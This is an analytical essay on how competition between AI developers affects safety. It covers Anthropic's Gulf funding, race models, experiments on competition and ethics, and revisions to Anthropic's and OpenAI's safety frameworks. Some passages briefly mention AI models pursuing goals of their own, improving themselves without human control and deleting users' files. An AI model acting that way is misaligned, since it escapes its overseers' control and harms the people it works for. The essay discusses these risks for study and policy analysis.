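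His reason was that Anthropic needed the capital to stay competitive, and he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest. He wanted to limit the arrangement to a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", according to The American Bazaar. He distinguished between letting a Gulf government profit from Anthropic and giving it power over the company or its technology. OpenAI's partnership with the UAE goes much further, because it also places data centres in the country and brings AI into its government.

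Anthropic then took the money, naming the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in a $13 billion round announced on 2 September 2025, two days before it published the ownership rule. MGX co-led its next round, in February 2026. Four American investors led a later round of $65 billion, so by then Anthropic could evidently raise large sums elsewhere.

Anthropic's voting rules limit shareholders' power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for a stock market listing, gives a company owned by the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. No Gulf fund could outvote these two bodies. But a fund can have influence without votes if the company expects to ask it for more money. The founders' special shares also date only from the listing, more than a year after Amodei's message.

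Before Anthropic's listing in November 2026, banks turned away orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, or warned these investors that they were unlikely to receive shares. In *Anthropic IPO Reportedly Closed To China, Hong Kong Buyers, Mirroring SpaceX Playbook*, Nayar attributes this partly to US rules on trade in defence technology. Banks had treated Chinese investors the same way when Musk's SpaceX went public earlier that year, so the exclusion is poor evidence of Anthropic's own principles. The exclusion may also be temporary, since Chinese investors could buy SpaceX shares once trading began.

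### Democracy or alignment with Washington?

The best defence of working with Gulf governments is that they will get AI from someone. If American companies supply it, those governments have less reason to buy from China, and the US government can set security conditions. Before Stargate UAE, American officials hoped that commercial ties such as Microsoft's partnership with G42 would draw the UAE away from Chinese technology. *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2024) examines that partnership and finds that this aim conflicted with the wish to control exports of advanced chips. The partners eventually scaled back their plans.

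This defence works only if China could offer a realistic alternative. Chinese developers are short of chips, so Beijing would struggle to supply a comparable cluster now. It could more easily offer cheap open-weight models, or more chips in a few years. The main benefit of an American partnership might therefore be that it would make it expensive for the UAE to switch to Chinese suppliers later.

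Critics worry that countries will become dependent on foreign AI. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that this happens when countries build it into essential services, because replacing it is then costly. This dependence would keep the UAE away from China, but it also weakens the country's claim to "sovereign" AI. OpenAI also depends on the UAE for money and electricity.

A larger gap in the defence is that keeping the UAE away from China does not protect people in the UAE from their own government, even if it helps the United States in its rivalry with Beijing. Amodei argued for democratic leadership partly because AI could remove the limits on repression. American AI could remove them too, even for an allied government that might be less dangerous abroad than China's.

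Critics conclude that the companies divide countries by whether they are aligned with Washington rather than by whether they are democracies. US policy openly divides them this way. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan offers American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and both Qatar and the UAE have signed a US-led declaration on AI supply chains. Stargate UAE fits the critics' conclusion well, because OpenAI developed it with the US government and called the result democratic. The list of countries in Anthropic's ownership rule also fits their conclusion.

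Two of Anthropic's decisions fit the democratic reading better. In 2024 it refused money from Saudi Arabia, an American partner. A company that cared only about alignment with the United States would have had no reason to do so, though Anthropic's stated reason was national security, not the Saudi political system. In 2026 it rejected the Pentagon's terms, holding the US government itself to a standard on surveillance. Anthropic has been stricter about how governments may use Claude than about which governments may profit from it.

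The need for capital explains the Gulf investments better than either reading does. Amodei justified the money by the cost of keeping up with other developers, most of which are American, and not as a way to draw Qatar or the UAE away from China. Competition with those companies led Anthropic to relax its caution towards authoritarian investors, even as it cited the danger from an authoritarian state as a reason to turn customers away.

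## What do models and experiments say about competition and safety?

Anthropic justified seeking Gulf money by citing the cost of keeping up with other developers, most of them American. The same pressure could lead a developer to spend less on safety or to release a model too soon. Researchers have modelled when this would happen, and economists and psychologists have studied how competition changes behaviour in experiments and in other industries. The models show that a race can be dangerous even if nobody in it is reckless. The studies mostly support this, but their settings are quite unlike an AI company.

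### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

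A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level more than *D* below the leader's. It can compare two expected payoffs:

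- If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- If it overtakes, its own safety level is just under *s* − *D*, so it gets almost *s* − *D*.

The follower holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which is true when *s* is no higher than *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or the maximum of 1 if *D*/*e* is higher than that.

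| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a leader that tried to be safer by choosing *s* = 0.8 would lose the race, because the follower would get almost 0.6 by overtaking but only 0.4 by letting the leader win. If the lead were wide enough or enmity low enough, the follower would no longer do better by overtaking.

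The effect of a wider lead supports Anthropic's claim that a lead leaves room for safety. The effect of enmity fits the race framing less well, because the enmity in this formula is the follower's. The leader has to worry only about whether its rival would rather gamble than lose. It can take more safety precautions if losing is tolerable for the rival, for example because the winner would share the benefits. A plan to isolate China until it stops competing would make losing less tolerable and leave the leader less room for safety.

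Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, but a leading American company has both American and Chinese rivals, whose motives differ. If the rule applies to each rival separately, the rival with the lowest *D*/*e* limits how much safety the company can choose without being overtaken. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American rival is 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese rival is 0.4 behind with enmity of 0.8. The company could choose a safety level of up to 0.5 and stay ahead of the Chinese rival, but only up to 0.4 and stay ahead of the American one. A larger lead over China would not raise the 0.4 limit. A national lead therefore does not automatically give a company time for safety.

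The formula also assumes that the follower weighs the risks sensibly. If a follower 0.2 behind took no precautions, the leader could win only by cutting its safety to just below 0.2. A leader that wrongly believed its rival was this reckless would make the same cut and unnecessarily run a risk of about 80 percent. Companies' beliefs about their rivals can therefore matter as much as the rivals' actions.

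### More teams and more information

The model has one more quantity, the range of capabilities among the teams. When the range is wide, skill mostly decides who wins and a team gains little by cutting corners. When it is narrow, risk-taking decides the race. If capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
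|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to the race usually increases the danger. When teams don't know anyone's capability, a team with four equal rivals has a one in five chance of winning. Its own lack of precautions harms it only if it wins, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions than it would in a race of two. When teams know everyone's capability, adding teams increases the danger because the gap between the best two tends to shrink.

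An exception occurs when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to skimp on safety, whereas teams without that information can only guess what they would gain by it. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, a race in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities can be safer than one in which each knows only its own, so more information does not always increase the danger.

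AI developers publish their scores on the same tests, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top one. Secrecy might reduce the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can also make trust harder to build. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities) harder to sustain. This is compatible with the older model, in which each team chooses its safety level once and cannot bargain, so knowing more about a rival only increases the temptation to cut safety. Companies that want to slow down together need to know that the others are keeping their word.

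### Why more companies can mean more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. The main assumptions are that companies believe being first is enormously valuable, and that a catastrophe would hurt everyone, including companies that had stayed out of the race (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

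As the number of companies grows, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a company would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

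The model could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. It could also explain why companies ask for regulation, since a rule that binds all of them reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. But the model doesn't show that any particular executive reasons this way. Someone who thinks the benefits of AGI outweigh the risks would also build it and could want rules.

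The effect of the number of companies depends on the assumption that they divide a fixed pool of resources. In practice, new companies often bring their own money, as xAI did when it raised funds in the Gulf, so the result applies more directly to merging or splitting existing developers than to the arrival of a new one. Merging developers would also concentrate power, which is the danger that Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes.

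Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also raises the risk of catastrophe if the number of companies is above a critical number. Below that number, companies put enough of the extra resources into safety to lower the risk, so limiting computing power could increase the risk in an industry with few developers. The economists also find that a cautious public project could help in some circumstances by encouraging private companies to be more careful. Such a project would be very different from a government project meant to beat China.

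Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can sometimes gain by committing to slower, safer development. Its competitors feel less pressure and slow down too, which can leave all the companies better off. The commitment has to be credible because a company would otherwise be tempted to announce a slowdown, wait for its rivals to follow and then speed up again.

Armstrong and colleagues do not examine a binding promise of complete safety, but their payoffs show when one would be worthwhile. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 and enmity is 0.5 on both sides. In the ordinary race, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2 and leaves an 80 percent risk of disaster. If it instead binds itself to complete safety, the follower overtakes it by cutting its own safety only to just below 0.9. The risk of disaster falls to about 10 percent, and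 the former leader's expected payoff rises to about 0.45 even though it loses the race.

With enmity of 0.9, the leader would do worse by keeping the promise, getting about 0.09 compared with 0.11 in the ordinary race. A company can accept the risk of going slower if losing to its rival would be bearable. This is more likely between two American companies than between companies that each regard the other's government as an enemy, so describing AI as a struggle between political systems makes voluntary restraint harder.

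### Does the danger itself discourage racing?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a larger danger doesn't make the players more careful, even though a catastrophe would hurt all of them. The harm appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the comparison that determines when to deploy AGI. However terrible the catastrophe would be, a company has no reason to hold back if it expects the same catastrophe either way.

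Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result with a model in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

A company or state has more reason to hold back if doing so reduces the danger it faces. For example, according to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, some people attribute the rare use of biological weapons partly to the high risk of infecting the user, which a state can avoid by not using them. An AI developer can avoid causing a disaster itself, but it can still be harmed by one that a rival causes. The more convinced a developer is that a rival will soon build the same system with fewer precautions, the less its own caution seems to achieve.

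*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common premise in this debate that AGI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. It argues that advocates of racing may overestimate its benefits and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, holding back might serve a country's own interests better than racing. This part of the argument depends on how opponents react, which the evidence on China's intentions leaves open.

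### When can competitors cooperate?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines what would let AI companies keep up their safety work while competing on everything else. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper describes a choice between developing responsibly and cutting corners, in which each company's payoff depends on what the other does.

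Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 4 if both develop responsibly and 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each company then does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer to be responsible together. Now suppose that customers punish a company that is less careful than its rival, which reduces the payoff of 5 to 3. A company then does better on average by developing responsibly if it thinks there is more than a one in two chance that its rival will do the same. If it also comes to see mutual corner-cutting as worse, with a payoff of 0.5 instead of 1, a chance of more than one in three is enough.

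Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company trusts the other to cooperate.
- Both gain a lot if they cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and its rival doesn't.
- A company gains little by exploiting a rival's cooperation.
- Both lose a lot if neither cooperates.

Trust and the payoffs from cooperation reinforce each other, because a company with more to gain from cooperating is easier to trust. Transparency about plans and safety work also makes a company easier to trust. Cooperation is harder when two front-runners are close together, since each has more to gain by betraying the other.

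Cooperation is also easier when companies expect to deal with each other repeatedly, because each can build a reputation and punish a broken promise. A race that ends when someone reaches AGI would remove that expectation. Anthropic describes a contest without a finish line, in which the pressure never stops but companies have time to respond if one of them cheats. In that respect, its picture is more hopeful than the sprint that some officials imagine.

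All of this assumes that being first gives a company at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues accept that this may be false. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. Some studies they cite find that these benefits often exceed those of going first. Chinese developers have followed American ones within months, which suggests that a lead in AI has so far been hard to protect. If so, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed than the models assume. They may still hurry, because customers can leave for a better product and because many executives believe that a lead in AGI will be easier to protect.

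### A simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a contest. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

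The player who had advanced further won a prize of 100 units, many times what a single round could pay. But a setback could wipe out everything the winner had earned. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

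Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their opponents. When the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. This resembles the fear of a less careful rival that AI companies describe.

The evidence is weaker for the effect that gives the paper its title. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step that player was ahead. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates show no such reduction. The researchers found all these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they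 warn that the patterns may not be causal. A new experiment would be needed to confirm them.

The game also differs from the models in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. People might be more careful if their choices endangered others, or less careful if they expected to suffer from an opponent's choices anyway.

Every participant received the same description of the task, so the experiment cannot show whether calling AI development a race makes people less careful. To test this, researchers would have to give two groups identical rules and payoffs but describe the task as a race to only one of them. Any difference in behaviour would come from the framing. Another version could describe the opponent as a foreign or a domestic company, which would separate the effect of rivalry between states from that of ordinary competition.

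### Does competition make people behave worse?

In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues collected much more evidence on a broader question, whether competition affects moral behaviour. They asked 45 research teams to design separate experiments. They then recruited 18,123 people online, about 400 for each design, and randomly assigned them to a version with competition or one without.

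In one experiment participants earned 10 pence for each puzzle they said they had solved, so they could profit by lying. In the competitive version they earned an extra 70 pence if they reported more puzzles than another participant. In a different experiment participants positioned sliders on a screen, in some cases competing for a £10 bonus, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

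Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.085 standard deviations, which is less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. A randomly chosen person who had competed would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition made no difference.

The results also varied widely between designs. Four experiments found clear evidence that competition made behaviour worse, and one that it made behaviour better. The half of the designs that other researchers had rated more highly showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single design picked at random could plausibly show anything from a moderate harmful effect to a modest beneficial one. The simulated AI race was a single design, which is also a reason not to rely on it too much.

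The experiments do not show that competition hardly matters for AI safety. Huber and colleagues mostly measured honesty and generosity when small sums were at stake. In the race models, a company cuts safety to improve its chance of winning a huge prize, even if its managers are as decent as before. The effect of competition was not clearly different in the 26 of 45 designs where immoral behaviour helped people win, but there were too few designs to detect a modest difference. The experiments are better evidence against the idea that competition corrupts people in general than against the idea that companies respond to incentives.

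### What happened in other industries

Vehicle emissions testing shows how companies respond when customers want something harmful. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Drivers want their vehicles to pass, so they prefer lenient tests, which are illegal and expose other people to pollution. Facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed, which gave them a motive to be lenient.

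The study has a very large sample and examines choices that had real consequences. But it compares facilities that faced different amounts of competition, and those facilities may also have differed in other ways, such as the condition of the vehicles they tested.

Carmakers are closer to AI developers in size. Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and made it behave differently. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used cars' actual emissions to study cheating more widely. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead. They found that stronger competition was associated with more cheating.

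A race to be first could also reduce quality without anyone breaking a rule. Scientists who fear that a rival will publish before them have a reason to check their results less thoroughly, much as a developer might shorten its safety tests to release a model before a competitor. Later researchers can, however, correct a flawed scientific result.

Other industries have avoided a race to the bottom. Drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market early, but they do not generally compete by making their medicines less safe. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers penalize companies for safety failures.

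Companies can also set rules for themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear plants have an industry body that inspects them and spreads good practice, and chemical companies have a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

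### What AI customers can and cannot see

Competition can improve safety if customers can judge it. People who know which products are dangerous will pay less for them or buy something else, and a company that sells them loses its reputation. The same mechanism had a bad result in the emissions tests, where facilities competed to offer what customers wanted and could observe, which was a pass. If drivers had wanted accurate tests and been able to recognize them, competition would probably have made the tests more accurate.

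Customers of AI companies notice many failures, and a business will not keep paying for an agent that deletes its files or a chatbot that insults its clients. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that work on such problems is hard to separate from work on product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident. The paper does not measure this effect, but the argument fits the way companies advertise reliability.

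Competition gives companies much less reason to reduce catastrophic risks. A customer can't easily find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and most of the victims would not be customers. As evidence that companies neglect these risks, the same paper cites a growing number of reports that they have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Competition could therefore make AI products better and safer to use every year while making a catastrophe more likely. Laws that require developers to publish their test results would help customers and investors see some of the differences in risk between models, but most of the potential victims would still not be customers.

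In an online experiment, strangers make quick decisions alone for a few pence. An AI company has lawyers, a board, employees who may object and a reputation to lose, all of which could make it more careful than the participants were. But it also competes for a prize that its leaders may consider the most valuable in history. The small number of frontier developers matters as well, because a handful of companies can watch one another and negotiate far more easily than 11,000 testing facilities can. However, closely matched companies also have the most to gain by cutting corners. None of the experiments shows which of these differences matters most.

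This evidence applies even less to rivalry between states. In the industries that kept competition safe, a government could punish every important competitor. The US government could do the same with American developers, but no authority can fine both an American and a Chinese company for skimping on safety tests.

In the invented example of the two rivals, the leader could choose a safety level no higher than 0.4 because its American competitor was close behind. If a law required all American developers to meet a level of 0.5, that competitor could no longer overtake it by taking more risks, and the leader would still be ahead of the Chinese company. A stricter law would let the Chinese company win, unless the United States widened its lead, reduced the hostility or reached an agreement with China.

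## Have companies weakened their safety commitments because of competition?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened parts of their safety frameworks, citing the behaviour of other developers as one reason, though neither named China. Later in 2026, both companies also adopted stricter rules while still competing with each other, so competition does not always weaken safety commitments.

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and the frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. A developer that adopts one agrees to have the required safeguards in place before going further, but each company writes its own framework and can change it.

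### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI writes that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 but kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

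Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams, it recommends that a developer be able to show that even attackers backed by powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage is to do ambitious security research, keep full logs of its AI development and systematically test Claude's behaviour. The company writes that it cannot guarantee on its own how safe such advanced AI will be.

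Anthropic describes its reason as a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. So the company gave up its pledge before any rival had forced it to choose between keeping the pledge and falling behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that he saw little sense in "unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

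Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- **It is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are all careful.** If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

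Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are each about to build a highly capable model. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and one competitor takes few precautions, so neither promise applies. Racing is most dangerous in this situation, but the policy does not require Anthropic to delay. The company can still pause whenever it thinks it should, which a revision in April 2026 made clearer (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, which took effect in July, kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

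In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models, including whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks. It must also get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic lists its safety goals in a public roadmap, but writes that these "are not hard commitments".

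The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the rewrite as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. He also reports Holden Karnofsky's defense of the change, which is that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and aspirational goals work better. Karnofsky may be right that a company can't foresee which safeguards it will need. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected that situation to arise.

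### Relaxing a safeguard because a rival has none

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had added a marginal risk clause to its own rules. Such a clause lets a developer relax a safeguard if a rival has already released a comparable model without that safeguard.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of threat. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it accepts three further conditions:

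- Lowering the requirements must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

An invented example shows how such a clause could work. Developers A, B and C each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. B and C use filters that block 95 percent of dangerous requests, but A releases its model without a filter. B loosens its filter, reasoning that anyone with bad intentions can now use A's model and that a strict filter mostly annoys legitimate biologists. C then cites both A and B to justify loosening its own filter even further.

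| Stage | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A releases without a filter | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| B cites A | 0% | 70% | 95% |
| C cites A and B | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| A adds a filter | 95% | 70% | 50% |

While A has no filter, B and C can both argue that they add little risk, and both remain more protective than A. If A then adds a filter, anyone who wants to misuse a model will go to C, so the risk that C called marginal becomes the main one. Under OpenAI's conditions, C could no longer justify its weak filter, and once C had strengthened it, B would have no weaker rival to cite. But OpenAI's clause sets no date for a review and does not explicitly require the company to restore a safeguard. Without the condition about staying more protective, B and C could go on citing each other. If A's model were open-weight, A could not withdraw it, and B and C would have a permanent excuse.

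OpenAI does limit the effect of a rival's release in another way, by measuring how much a model would help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's new model can therefore change which safeguards OpenAI requires, but it cannot make OpenAI's own model look harmless by comparison.

Anthropic's 2026 policy also allows the company to argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already create. If it relies partly on this argument when the risk across the industry is high, it has to compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and Anthropic's independent trust must both approve. Unlike OpenAI's conditions, which restrict how far it can lower a safeguard, Anthropic's mostly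 concern who approves the decision and what the public learns about it. They do not require Anthropic to stay more protective than its rivals.

The rival that triggers a marginal risk clause may well be Chinese, although OpenAI names no country. Chinese developers are close behind American ones and often release open-weight models, some with much weaker safeguards. Anthropic's rewrite reflects a different worry, because a company that pauses loses ground first to its closest competitors, and most of those are American. Competition from China may therefore have more effect on how far companies can lower their safeguards than on whether an American company feels able to pause.

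### Is it a good excuse?

In the example, B is right that a strict filter prevents little harm while A has no filter. If B also lost customers and influence by keeping its filter, this could even make matters worse. This is the best defence of making safety rules depend on rivals, but it requires B to be right about how its choice affects everyone else. A leading company's decisions influence its competitors. In the economists' model of companies racing to AGI, a credible commitment to go slower can lead rivals to slow down too, an effect that a company leaves out if it measures only its own marginal risk.

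The company also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether a change would meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

A fixed limit on acceptable risk would make this kind of reasoning harder. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed methods for deciding how safe nuclear power had to be. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life. He did this work during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, and he thought democratic institutions should decide how much risk was acceptable, with engineers supplying the estimates.

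OpenAI and Anthropic set no such number. OpenAI defines severe harm precisely but requires only safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used the supposed race with China to justify lower standards, mainly for military AI. They do not measure whether the race framing changed any company's rules. Their precedent still shows that engineers can set strict limits during a much more dangerous race, but it does not show how to calculate a limit for AI, because nobody has decades of AI accident records.

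### Which rival did the companies name?

The table covers the main changes to the two companies' rules, including two that made them stricter.

| Company and date | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Rival named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Tests after six months or a fourfold rise in effective compute | Rushed tests were worse | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release above "medium" risk | "High" models allowed with sufficient safeguards | The lower levels had no role in practice | None |
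| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tests for dangerous persuasion | Persuasion moved outside the framework | It does not fit the definition of severe harm | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No marginal risk clause | Marginal risk clause | A rival's release could raise the overall risk | Other developers |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | "Minor revision" | None |
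| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay promised in two situations | Collective action problem | Other developers |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No safety case needed for research with AI agents | Approved safety case needed | Fast-growing capabilities | None |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No waiting period | 14 days before a new model helps to develop others | Preventing AI from improving itself without human control | None |

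The companies cited competitors as a reason for two of the six looser rules, and did not cite a foreign state for any. Those two changes are the most important because they let a company go ahead with weaker safeguards than it had once thought necessary. "Other developers" could include Chinese ones, but the companies did not present either change as a way to keep democracies ahead. Amodei and Altman have made that argument many times elsewhere, so they could easily have made it here.

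OpenAI's change to its release limit was smaller than it looked. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now release "High" ones. But OpenAI's first framework (2023) applied that limit to the risk left after safeguards, whereas "High" now describes what a model can do before them. A model with strong enough safeguards could be released under either rule. Removing persuasion from the framework was a clearer loss. Fortune described this as replacing mandatory testing for disinformation with voluntary consideration, although OpenAI still prohibits using its products for political manipulation.

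Companies do not always give their real reasons for changing a safety commitment. A company may relax a rule to save money or release a product sooner, then describe the change as a clarification. It may also blame competitors for a decision it would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting the rule was too expensive.

### Were the old rules unworkable?

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had used the extra time to improve them. It concluded that testing every three months forced its staff to rush. It also could not yet predict future capabilities as confidently as the policy assumed. By 2026 it considered its detailed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid.

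The test for AI that speeds up AI research was also becoming hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after the announcement.

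Whether the company was replacing a test that no longer worked or removing a rule just before it became a burden, difficulties with testing explain only part of the rewrite. Competition better explains why the company dropped its promise to pause. A company without rivals could have kept the promise and dealt with those difficulties by designing better tests or leaving a wider margin for error.

Federal policy made competition matter more. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Anthropic writes in its new policy that the best solution is for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of every relevant developer. The federal government had shown no sign of requiring this and was discouraging the states from regulating AI. If it had imposed a common rule, Anthropic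 would have had much less reason to give up its own.

Pressure from the Pentagon also seems unlikely to have caused the rewrite, although the new policy took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had set at least one goal in the accompanying roadmap by 19 February, so the rewrite was well under way before the ultimatum. The Pentagon was also demanding changes to the usage policy, which the rewrite did not change, and Anthropic refused those demands two days after the ultimatum.

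### Have companies tested less carefully?

A looser framework matters less if a company still tests as carefully as before. Public evidence on whether companies do is limited, and much of it comes from the companies themselves or from people in dispute with them.

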